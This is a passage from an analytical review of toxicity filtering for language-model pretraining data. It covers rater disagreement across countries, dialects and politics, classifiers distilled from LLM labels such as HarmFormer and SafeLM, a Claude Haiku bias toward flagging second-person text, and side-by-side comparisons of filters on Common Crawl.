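The paper argues that Perspective was never fit for the central role researchers gave it, and that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools. It proposes, among other rules, that no tool should both label training data and grade the resulting models. The case against depending on a single company is strong, since the shutdown has now shown the harm this can do, but the case against the classifier itself is weaker. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective outperformed academic models at detecting hate speech in realistic conditions, and that its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors. Longpre and colleagues consider it far more accurate than word lists.

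Jigsaw's toxicity labels will also remain in use after the service ends. Jigsaw released about 160,000 Wikipedia comments rated by 5,000 crowd workers, and about two million labeled comments from the Civil Comments platform. The classifiers in *Dolma* and *Data, Data Everywhere* were trained on this data, as was Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Developers who switch to Detoxify can keep a fixed version on their own machines, but they will still filter by much the same idea of toxicity as Perspective's.

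## Raters in different countries and groups judge the same sentences

Jigsaw's merged labels don't show how often its raters disagreed. Other research teams kept the individual answers and recorded who gave them, to find out whether people with different nationalities, politics or values judge the same text differently.

### Five English-speaking countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built the CREHate dataset for *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. They asked 1,061 people from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label 1,580 posts as hateful or not. Of these posts, 980 came from an existing, mostly American dataset. The team found the other 600 on Reddit and YouTube by searching for words that local people had named as terms for frequently hated groups. Five people from each country labeled each post, and their majority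 vote became that country's label.

All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Four of the five agreed on another 25.5%, and the countries split 3 to 2 on the remaining 18.3%. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%). Raters in Australia and Britain labelled a post complaining that Malays act "holier than thou" as hateful, but raters in Singapore, where the post came from, did not.

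Nationality matters less than it appears to from these numbers, because any two panels of five people often disagree. When the team drew random panels from each post's 25 labels, ignoring nationality, the panels agreed 81% of the time. Panels from two different countries agreed 78.8% of the time on average, about two percentage points less. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of nationality, because the random panels mixed nationalities, and two panels from the same country would probably agree more often. For Singapore and South Africa, the gap was seven points, far too large to be due to chance.

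### Offensiveness in 21 countries

For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 fluent English speakers from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 35 comments from Jigsaw's datasets, plus five that tested their attention, on a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). The team later released the ratings as *D3CODE* (2024).

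The average score was 1.19 in Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in Oceania and in a group of Asian countries that includes China. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Age, gender and social status did not explain the differences.

Differences between individuals again accounted for much more of the variance in the ratings (39.5%) than differences between countries (2.9%) or regions (0.7%). Part of the individual share probably reflects how people use a five-point scale or how carefully they read, rather than what they value. The study may also understate differences between whole populations, because fluent English speakers who take online surveys may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are.

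Participants also filled out a questionnaire on six moral concerns. Two of them, Care (not hurting others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation), helped explain the regional differences. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, while the figure for Purity was 0.05. The paper calls the role of moral values "crucial", which seems too strong for effects of this size.

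Davani and colleagues also compared their raters with Perspective, whose scores correlated best with majority votes in Latin America and the Arab countries and worst in Oceania and the Asian group, although the researchers assume that the websites using its English version were mostly North American.

In a study from Google DeepMind, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalyzed both datasets together with six others. These eight were the only ones among 1,062 candidates that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. The team sorted countries into cultural zones, based largely on the World Values Survey, and tested whether a rater's zone helps to predict their ratings. Their basic model is

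rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + noise,

and the extended model adds a term for the rater's zone. The extra term significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. On average it explained about 5% of the differences in strictness between raters, roughly as much as age, gender and ethnicity together.

CREHate was one of the two exceptions. This doesn't refute Lee and colleagues, because the added term raises or lowers all of a rater's scores by the same amount. The term can show that one culture is stricter than another, but not that two equally strict cultures object to different posts.

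Saakyan and colleagues also estimate that labeling without regard to culture would mark about 10% of items as safe even though raters from at least one of four broad types of culture consider them unsafe. Dividing cultures more finely would probably raise this figure.

### Telling raters the dialect

C4's word list removed a large share of the pages classed as African American English, and the labels used to train classifiers have a similar problem. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labeled by crowd workers, one of 25,000 tweets and one of 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with Blodgett and colleagues' model. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).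 A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9% of those in White-aligned English.

These correlations could have an explanation other than bias. The smaller collection started from a search for hate-speech terms, which also finds friendly tweets with reclaimed slurs, and the researchers had to assume that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average. Their experiment avoids this problem because three separate groups of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet, another also learned its likely dialect, and the third had instructions to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

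| Information given to raters | Could offend someone | Offends the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are significant except the effect of dialect on whether raters were offended themselves. About a quarter of the "could offend someone" labels therefore depended on what the raters believed about the author. The experiment can't show which labels are correct. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced. The remedy is also hard to apply to web pages, which rarely state the author's background. Developers could show raters an automatic guess at the dialect, but Deas and colleagues found that such guesses are often wrong.

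### Politics and beliefs

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of raters in the United States. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five posts were racist toward Black people but contained no swear words, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but were otherwise harmless. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post.

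People who scored high on a questionnaire about racist beliefs tended to find the racist posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), as did conservatives (−0.37) and people who oppose any restriction on offensive speech (−0.39). But conservatives (0.17) and people with traditional values (0.25) tended to find swearing more offensive. A classifier trained only on conservatives' labels would tend to remove more swearing and less racism than one trained on liberals' labels.

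The evidence on dialect is weaker. In the 15-post study, racist beliefs had no significant link with how offensive people found posts in African American English, and only a slight link (0.09) with how racist they found them. In the larger study, the link with offensiveness fell just short of significance, though conservatives rated the posts as more offensive and more racist. The paper's abstract still reports that people with racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of such research, repeats this.

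Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the five posts in African American English, which surprised the researchers. If this holds more widely, recruiting more Black raters would not by itself correct the labels, and telling all raters about the dialect might help more.

### Careless labels, missing context and different values

Careless labeling is the easiest cause of disagreement to fix, and both attention checks and majority votes help. If each of five raters mislabels 10% of posts at random, the majority will be wrong on 0.9%.

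Adding raters doesn't help when a text lacks the context needed to judge it. As *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out, whether a post with a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it. An insult may be a quotation from someone the author is criticizing, and irony may be obvious only to readers who know the rest of the thread. Without the thread or some information about the author, raters can only guess. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends reprocessing such items or leaving them out of the dataset, but a classifier trained without them will still encounter quotations and irony on the web.

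If people disagree because of their values, adding raters only measures the disagreement more precisely. Suppose 60% of a population considers a joke toxic. A random panel of five, deciding by majority vote, will label it toxic 68% of the time. A panel of 101 will label it toxic 98% of the time, so the label becomes reliable, but 40% of the population still disagrees with it.

Clearer instructions can make such labels more uniform, because raters then apply the instructions instead of their own opinions. But *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that no set of instructions can fully define a subjective concept without distorting it. The experiments support this view. Davani and colleagues gave half their participants a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were smaller in that half (F = 15.22, compared with 18.95 in the other half)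 but still significant. Lee and colleagues showed all their raters a United Nations definition of hate speech, with examples, and labels from different countries still differed on 44% of the posts.

It is unclear which cause of disagreement between raters is most common. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, classified 2,574 tweets on which five raters had disagreed. They attributed 66% of the cases mainly to the raters' values and sensitivities, 34% to ambiguity or missing context, and 0.5% to carelessness. Carelessness was rare partly because the dataset's creators had already excluded unreliable workers. Lee and colleagues applied the same scheme to 400 disputed posts and attributed more of them to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, than to values (44.3% versus 37.5%).

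In both studies, the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text without asking the raters, so the figures are educated guesses. Sandri and colleagues, for example, assumed that personal bias was the likely cause when a tweet was about a divisive topic such as the pandemic. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, makes a similar criticism.

### Two documents with a 3-to-2 split

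Suppose five people label two forum posts. In the first, a gay man greets his friends with a reclaimed slur. Three straight raters label the post toxic, and two gay raters label it acceptable. The second post argues, without rude words, that immigrants are unfit to live among decent people. Two immigrants label it toxic, and three non-immigrants label it acceptable.

| Rule | Reclaimed slur | Polite contempt |
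|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Removed | Kept |
| Remove if any rater objects | Removed | Removed |
| Follow raters from the group concerned | Kept | Removed |

Majority vote and the group rule give opposite results for both posts. The chosen rule sets the labels in a classifier's training data, and the classifier, rather than five people, then labels millions of similar web pages the same way.

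The "any rater objects" rule protects people whose objections a majority would ignore, but it also lets one rater's mistake remove a page. If each rater independently objects to 2% of acceptable pages, at least one of five will object to 9.6% of them. In the first section's example of a million pages, the rule would remove about 93,000 acceptable pages to catch at most 30,000 toxic ones. A majority rule would remove fewer than 100 acceptable pages, because at least three raters would have to make the same mistake. Real raters share some of their mistakes, so the actual difference between the two rules would be smaller.

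### Whose labels should count?

A developer can publish a single standard and train raters to apply it. Outsiders can then criticize the standard and check the labels against it. But raters can apply a bad standard consistently, and high agreement may make its writer's values look like facts about the text. A developer who copies the standard from the law still has to choose which country's law to use, because legal definitions differ.

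Majority voting doesn't require a theory of toxicity, and it corrects most careless mistakes. Its main weakness is that the same people are outvoted every time. In the 15-post study by Sap and colleagues, 13% of the participants were Black. A group of that size would hold a majority on fewer than 2% of randomly drawn panels of five, so when its members disagreed with everyone else, their view would almost never decide the label. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also warns that majority labels can be biased in subjective tasks.

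Developers can instead keep the disagreement and model it. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a classifier that learns to predict each rater's label separately, so it can show that people disagree about a page instead of giving only one score. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups raters by how often they agree with each other, which seems better than grouping them by country, given how much people from the same country differ. However, a corpus filter still has to keep or remove the page. If a model predicts that one group would object and another would not, the developer has to choose between them, and the method was supposed to make that choice less arbitrary.

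Finding people who can speak for a group is also hard. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, combines a written standard with local raters who judge severity within their own cultural context. All of its Hindi-language raters identified as Hindu, so that panel included no Indian Muslims.

The moral argument for giving more weight to the people a text targets is strong, because they suffer most of the harm and are more likely to recognize a coded insult or a friendly use of a slur. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, call for consulting affected groups about how training data represents them. The most serious objection is that people are partial to their own side. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) describes experiments on this, including one in which 320 Americans, half of whom believed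 in human-made climate change, flagged comments aimed at climate activists or at people who reject that belief. If every group can decide what counts as an attack on itself, political and religious movements can have criticism removed as abuse. A developer could limit the rule to vulnerable groups, but would then have to decide which groups are vulnerable. Members of the same group may also disagree.

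Finally, developers could leave disputed text in the corpus and let users choose how the finished model behaves. Users can't restore text that a filter removed before pretraining, but they can choose different settings for a children's tutor and a historian's research assistant. This works well for swearing, where the person who chooses the setting is usually the one who reads the output, but badly for hatred. Someone who wants leaflets against immigrants will choose the most permissive setting, and the immigrants who receive the leaflets will have no say in that choice.

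## Classifiers trained on language models' labels

Human raters are slow and expensive, so several recent teams have used a language model for most of the labeling. The team writes instructions that define the categories, and a large model follows them to label a sample of pages. The team then trains a much smaller classifier to reproduce those labels, which researchers call distillation, and runs the classifier on the whole corpus.

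Developers need the small classifier because labeling a whole corpus with a language model is expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026), which describes a filter for school grade level rather than toxicity, estimates that labeling all of the FineWeb-Edu corpus with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. Ai2's rule-based filtering of a much larger collection cost $11,300. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B score Hindi documents for toxicity, trained lightweight classifiers on the scores, and used the classifiers on a corpus of 83 million documents. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) used the same method for Portuguese in *Tucano 2 Cool*.

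This is a version of the single published standard from the previous section, except that a model applies it instead of trained raters.

### HarmFormer's three classes

Mendu and colleagues, the Microsoft team that tested Perspective on web pages, built a filter called HarmFormer in this way. Most earlier filters sorted text into toxic and acceptable. HarmFormer has a third class, "topical", for pages that discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, which the team wants developers to keep. It classifies each page as safe, topical or toxic in five categories:

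| Category | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | Reports on extremist groups | Promotion of racial hatred |
| Ideological harm | Analysis of a conspiracy theory | Health disinformation |
| Sexual content | Sexual health advice | Graphic sexual exploitation |
| Illegal activities | Lessons in ethical hacking | Guides to financial fraud |
| Self-inflicted harm | Addiction recovery programs | Pro-anorexia communities |

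In principle, this solves both problems with C4's word list by counting the sentence that calls immigrants vermin as toxic, but not the page about breastfeeding. The team acknowledges that the categories leave out offenses specific to one culture, such as recommending head massages where people consider the head sacred.

The two experts who labeled the 491 test pages agreed at 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. This is high for such a subjective task, but the two are colleagues who applied the same guidelines. Their agreement suggests that people can apply the standard consistently, but it isn't evidence that outsiders would accept the standard.

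The team then wrote a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions, examples and a request to reason step by step. On the experts' pages, GPT-4o identified toxic pages with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79, compared with 0.80 and 0.51 for Perspective. With the same prompt, recall was only 0.55 for Gemini 2 Flash and 0.23 for Gemma 2 27B, probably because the team had tuned the wording on GPT-4o. The labels therefore depend on the model as well as the prompt, so publishing the prompt doesn't fully define the standard. If OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, other researchers will have the same problem as Perspective's users.

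### Scores against copied labels

HarmFormer is a classifier with 149 million parameters, trained to predict GPT-4o's labels from up to 1,024 tokens of a page. GPT-4o labeled three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Of these, 258,000 were selected, leaving out most of the safe pages to balance the classes. On about 14,000 pages held out of training, HarmFormer had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81.

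HarmFormer therefore seems slightly better than the model it copies. But GPT-4o's scores measure agreement with the experts, and HarmFormer's measure agreement with GPT-4o.

| Toxic pages in each category | GPT-4o against experts: precision / recall | HarmFormer against GPT-4o: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.44 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.57 |
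| Sexual content | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Any category | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The problem is clearest in the row for self-inflicted harm, where the experts' set contained only 12 toxic pages. The scores imply that GPT-4o found 10 of them and wrongly flagged 7 other pages. HarmFormer's score of 0.88 means that it closely reproduces GPT-4o's decisions, which probably include many similar mistakes. A classifier can average out random errors in its training labels, but it learns the systematic ones.

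If HarmFormer catches 81% of the toxic pages that GPT-4o recognizes and none of those that GPT-4o misses, its recall by the experts' standard is only 0.64. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since HarmFormer should by chance catch a few of the pages that GPT-4o misses. The team also tested HarmFormer on 1,680 sentences that OpenAI had labeled, and found a recall of 0.84 but a precision of only 0.64. The comparison is imperfect because these are single sentences and OpenAI used its own definitions.

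Leaving out safe pages also raises the measured precision, as it did in the test of Perspective. GPT-4o labeled between 2.1% and 4.1% of pages in the three corpora as toxic, and the share in HarmFormer's test set must be higher. If that share was a third, as in the experts' set, precision would fall from 0.88 to 0.31 in a corpus with 3% toxic pages. The true precision is probably between these two values, because most of the omitted safe pages, such as product listings, are easy to classify.

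GPT-4o's recall of 0.79 may be too high for another reason. To find candidates for the experts, the team had GPT-4o screen a million pages with a broader prompt, which left about 50,000. A toxic page that GPT-4o didn't recognize at this stage was unlikely to reach the experts and be counted as a miss. The broader prompt had caught everything in a trial on about 200 pages, but the team had found those pages by searching for harmful topics, and they probably state their subject more plainly than a typical toxic page.

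### News reports that look like hate

HarmFormer is weakest on hate and violence, where it detects fewer than half of the pages that GPT-4o labels toxic. Its typical false positive is a news report that quotes a hateful statement without endorsing it. Mendu and colleagues trace these errors partly to GPT-4o, which makes them too. A report on a politician's speech against immigrants may quote the worst sentences of the speech, and only the surrounding text shows that the journalist doesn't endorse them.

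Pages that discuss hate are much more common than hateful pages. In FineWeb, GPT-4o labeled 3.5% of pages as topical for hate and violence and 0.3% as toxic. If HarmFormer wrongly flags a tenth of the topical pages, it will mistakenly remove 0.35% of the corpus to catch about 0.13% that is hateful. A model trained on the remaining text would learn less about hate crimes, extremist movements and the history of racism.

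Sexual content is easier to detect, probably because pornography has a distinctive vocabulary. C4's word list also worked better on sexual content. By GPT-4o's labels, 2.2% of pages in Common Crawl contain toxic sexual content, compared with 0.5% in C4, while toxic hate and violence makes up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of C4. HarmFormer gives a separate result for each category, so a developer could use it to remove pornography and keep pages it flags only as hate. This would leave some hateful pages in the corpus, but it would also keep many news reports.

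### SafeLM's broad scale

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for their SafeLM language models. They had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, score web pages from 0 (safe for all audiences) to 5 (highly unsafe), giving each page the highest score that applied.

The scale covers much more than toxicity. Mild medical or legal advice without a disclaimer scores 2. A brief mention of weapons or crime scores 3, so a labeler who followed the instructions literally would give many ordinary news articles a 3. Conspiracy theories score 4. Hate speech and publishing someone's personal details without consent both score 5.

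The team wanted to miss as little unsafe text as possible. FineWeb contains few unsafe pages, so they combined 30,000 examples from it with 9,000 toxic ones from the message board 4chan, Jigsaw's comments and the ToxiGen dataset. They gave unsafe examples 100 times the weight of safe ones when training their larger classifiers. They also split long pages into chunks and gave each page the score of its worst chunk. To filter their own data, they ran a small classifier and the language model Qwen 2.5-7B, and used the higher score.

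This combination found 95% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, and 75% of those it had scored 3 or higher. Llama Guard, a guardrail model from Meta, found 10% and 26%, and a profanity checker found 3% and 9%. As with HarmFormer, the test labels came from the model that had supplied the training data, so the comparison favors the team's own classifiers. The other tools also use narrower definitions, so Llama Guard would do badly on this test even if it recognized every page that Meta considers harmful.

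The choice of labeling model also affects the quality of the labels. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses that jokingly describes the sun as a glowing ball sending out radiation. Its stated reason was self-harm and radiation exposure. A small Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartners, for "illegal activity". Maini and colleagues noticed these errors because they compared several models with GPT-4o-mini and with human scores. A team that tried only one model might have missed the errors and trained its classifier on them.

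### An audit of the flagged documents

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran one of the published SafeLM classifiers on part of Dolma 3, Ai2's newer corpus. The classifier scored 4.7% of documents at 3 or higher, which the researchers treated as harmful, and 1.0% at 5, or "severe". They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model from Anthropic, rescore samples of these documents.

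Of 975 documents that the classifier had scored as severe, Claude confirmed 2.7%, or about 26. It scored 61% as benign, meaning 0 or 1. The typical errors were:

- WHOIS lookups, which show who registered a web address
- keywords related to piracy
- spam written to attract search engines
- safety data sheets for chemicals
- source code

Some of these errors probably result from the rating scale. WHOIS records often contain names and addresses, and the scale rates publishing personal details as severe. Safety data sheets describe poisons and explosives, though to prevent accidents. Errors on source code are harder to explain, but code probably resembles little in the classifier's training data.

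The 2.7% figure makes the classifier look worse than it is, because it counts a document that Claude scored 4 as an error. A fairer test is whether documents meet the cutoff of 3. Claude lowered the score of 85% of the documents that the classifier had scored 3, which make up more than half of everything it flagged. Adding the benign documents among those scored 5 implies that Claude put at least 60% of the flagged documents below the cutoff. Claude may be more lenient than GPT-4o-mini, and nobody reported having human raters check these samples. But most WHOIS lookups and source code are very unlikely to count as severely harmful under any reasonable standard.

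The rarity of severe documents also lowers precision, as in the first section's example. The classifier wrongly gave its highest score to just under 1% of all documents, but these outnumber the documents that correctly received that score by 36 to 1.

The audit did not measure how many harmful documents the classifier scored below 3, because both samples came from documents above the cutoff. If one in a thousand of the documents below the cutoff were severe, the classifier would have missed more than twice as many severe documents as it flagged.

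Minder and colleagues could tolerate the false positives because they mainly used the scores to decide where to insert short comments about values into the training text. A false positive usually added an unnecessary comment to a harmless document. For comparison, they trained a model that did not learn from the flagged documents, which contained 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the corpus. Most of those documents were probably acceptable. A classifier can therefore be accurate enough for annotating a corpus but too inaccurate for deleting parts of it.

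### Claude Haiku and the word "you"

Rathi and Radford simulated labeling errors by flipping labels at random and found that filtering was highly sensitive to this noise, though they could still make good filters from poor classifiers. Errors that follow a pattern can cause a different problem, because they remove one type of text much more often than others.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found such a pattern in comments on news sites. They wanted to know whether language models could replace Perspective in research on online conversations, and did not study corpus filtering. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments from Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, using the same question and definitions as the original crowd workers.

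The table shows how often each labeler called a comment toxic when the majority of crowd workers had not. The researchers compared the single rater with the majority of the other raters. They tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a smaller sample.

| Labeler | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 12% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet | 17% | 52% |
| Detoxify | 3% | 8% |
| One human rater | 6% | 10% |

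"You" here includes words such as "your" and "yourself". The pattern also held among comments of similar length and among comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting, so differences in length or rudeness are unlikely to fully explain it. In the latter group, Haiku's false positive rate rose from 8% to 43%.

To test whether the word itself was responsible, the researchers changed "you" to "they" or "them", and "your" to "their", in 24,116 comments, and had Haiku label both versions. Replacing one such word lowered Haiku's false positive rate by 4.8 percentage points, and replacing three lowered it by 13. Changing "they" to "you" in harmless comments raised the rate by about five points. For example, Haiku labelled a comment toxic if it recommended that "you" read an awesome article, but not if "you" was replaced with "they".

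The edited comments may be less toxic, because insulting people directly is arguably worse than insulting them behind their backs. This could explain part of the effect, since the edits also made Haiku flag fewer of the comments that people had called toxic. But it doesn't explain the article recommendation, and human raters reacted much less to the same words.

### Why overall agreement hides the pattern

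Researchers usually validate a labeler by comparing a few hundred of its labels with human ones and reporting kappa. Kappa is calculated only from the total numbers of correct and incorrect labels, so it does not show which texts are mislabeled.

The first section's filter wrongly removes 19,400 of 970,000 acceptable pages. Suppose 50,000 of the 970,000 are forum replies that address someone as "you". The filter removes 2% of these replies if its errors are spread evenly across the acceptable pages, and 39% if all the errors fall on the replies. Kappa is 0.64 in both cases.

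Yue and Vance give a real example. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often. Among comments that the crowd called non-toxic, 23% of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more levels down. The share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Changing the pronouns removed about two-thirds of this false rise.

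When the researchers had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many as the crowd had, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma 3 did (kappa 0.31 compared with 0.26). But toxicity still rose with depth under Haiku's labels, while it fell under Gemma's and the crowd's. Researchers could have seen from the agreement scores that the labels were poor, because every language model scored below a single human rater (0.43), but not which comments were affected.

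The false rise became slightly larger when the researchers told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic. It also grew when Haiku had more time to reason. Rewriting a labeler's prompt may therefore not correct its errors.

It is unclear how much of this applies to web pages. All seven language models in the study flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none, even when they flagged no more comments overall than the crowd. One of them was Qwen 2.5-7B, which Maini and colleagues used in their filter, though with different instructions. Haiku also showed the bias on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but a second-person word did not raise its false positive rate in conversations between people and chatbots. The bias may not affect recipes and repair manuals, which address the reader but aren't part of an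 argument. The parenting forum from the first section seems more at risk, since its members often give each other advice.

Developers could check this by having people label a sample of pages in each genre, including pages that the classifier would keep, and comparing error rates across genres. Yue and Vance chose comments for human labeling partly by their position in the thread, and found that about a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. A similar check on a corpus would need more labels because a corpus has many more kinds of text, but still only a small fraction of the three million pages that GPT-4o labeled for HarmFormer.

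## Several filters run on the same web pages

Most of the tests described so far measured one filter on its own test set, so their results are hard to compare. A few teams have run several filters on the same web pages. Without reliable labels for those pages, these comparisons can't show which filter is right, but they show how much the results depend on which filter a developer chooses.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's archive for August 2024. They used software to find people's names and link them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender, birthplace and occupation. They found about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people per sample. They classified each person as either Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African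 Americans.

They then applied seven filters. Two were word lists: Shutterstock's, which Google used for C4, and a list of racist and misogynist terms drawn from the Hatebase lexicon. Three were toxicity classifiers: Perspective, the *Dolma* classifier, and profanity-check, an open-source tool. The last two were quality classifiers, which they trained to tell random web pages apart from Wikipedia or from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

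| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| *Dolma* classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
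| Quality (OpenWebText) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Some of these differences come from how the researchers applied the filters. They removed individual sentences, whereas Google dropped a whole page for one match. This is probably why the Shutterstock list removed under 3% of mentions in their study but 21% of the text in C4. They also set Perspective's threshold at 0.8, while Welbl and colleagues used 0.2 or lower, which would remove far more.

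### Different filters flag different sentences

Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the *Dolma* classifier 2,649. Of the 459 sentences Perspective flagged, profanity-check also flagged 90% and the *Dolma* classifier 77%, so the three tools' results mostly overlap on the sentences that Perspective scores highest.

Beyond those, they agree much less. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the *Dolma* classifier flagged. Both tools flagged about 950 sentences, a quarter of the roughly 3,850 that at least one of them flagged. The *Dolma* classifier flagged somewhat more sentences overall, but this explains little of the disagreement, because profanity-check flagged enough sentences to match up to 81% of the classifier's. A developer who removes everything that either tool flags will delete about four times as many sentences as one who requires both to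 agree.

The word lists differed in subject. The Shutterstock list most often matched "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". The most frequent Hatebase matches included "slave", "blacks", "married to" and "of white". In sentences that name people, "married to" will usually introduce a husband or wife, and "Dick" is often a first name. Stranisci and Hardmeier interpret the Hatebase matches as showing a focus on racism and misogyny, but many of these matches are probably false positives.

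When filters disagree about a page, the one that flagged it may be right. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, ran three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl. The detectors flagged similar shares of the pages: 4.0% for HateSonar, a simple statistical classifier, 5.2% for DELIMIT, a neural one, and 6.4% for a word list that required three matches. But when the researchers read samples, they found that the word list flagged racial slurs, while HateSonar also flagged debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. Each method flagged clear hate speech that the others missed, so a developer who relies on any one of them will leave some in.

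Ai2 also compared the filters in its own pipeline on samples of 20 to 43 million web documents. According to *Dolma*, the text-quality rules, toxicity classifiers, deduplication and personal-data filters mostly selected different documents. The toxicity and personal-data filters overlapped slightly, which Ai2 attributes to hate speech often being directed at individuals.

### Women's names

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed women's names more often than men's. The gap was widest for profanity-check, which removed mentions of Western women at four times the rate for Western men. For Perspective the gap was tiny, at 0.13% versus 0.11%, or about four extra mentions per sample.

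Pornography explains part of the gap. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but it wasn't among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered text. "Model" was similarly overrepresented in the removed mentions of post-colonial women. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. But the filters also often removed mentions of actresses, singers and writers, and the researchers don't report how many of those sentences were sexual.

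The effect on the whole corpus is small. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions in the unfiltered samples. After filtering with the Shutterstock list, which removed the most text of the five harm filters, their share is 21.2%, by the figures in the table. The quality filters changed the balance more, and in the opposite direction. With the OpenWebText classifier, women's share rises to 24.7%. These figures concern people prominent enough for Wikipedia and Wikidata, and may not hold for text about or by other women.

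### Quality filters are a poor substitute

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether quality filters remove most abuse, which would make a separate toxicity step unnecessary. They counted how many of the sentences flagged by a word list or toxicity classifier survived the quality filters. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones. (The second figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 93.5%.) The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both classifiers therefore increased the share of flagged sentences in the corpus, the OpenWebText one by about a quarter.

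However, being flagged is weak evidence here that text is toxic. By the removal rates above, matches with the Shutterstock list make up roughly two-thirds or more of the flagged material. The rest includes sentences about who married whom, and a classifier trained to recognize Wikipedia ought to keep biographies that contain such sentences.

Luccioni and Viviano provide better evidence because they separated sexual text from hate. They scored each page by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the text, and divided the pages into three equal groups. The table compares all pages with the group that looked most like Wikipedia.

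| Pages flagged | All pages | Most Wikipedia-like third |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% |
| Three or more hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% |
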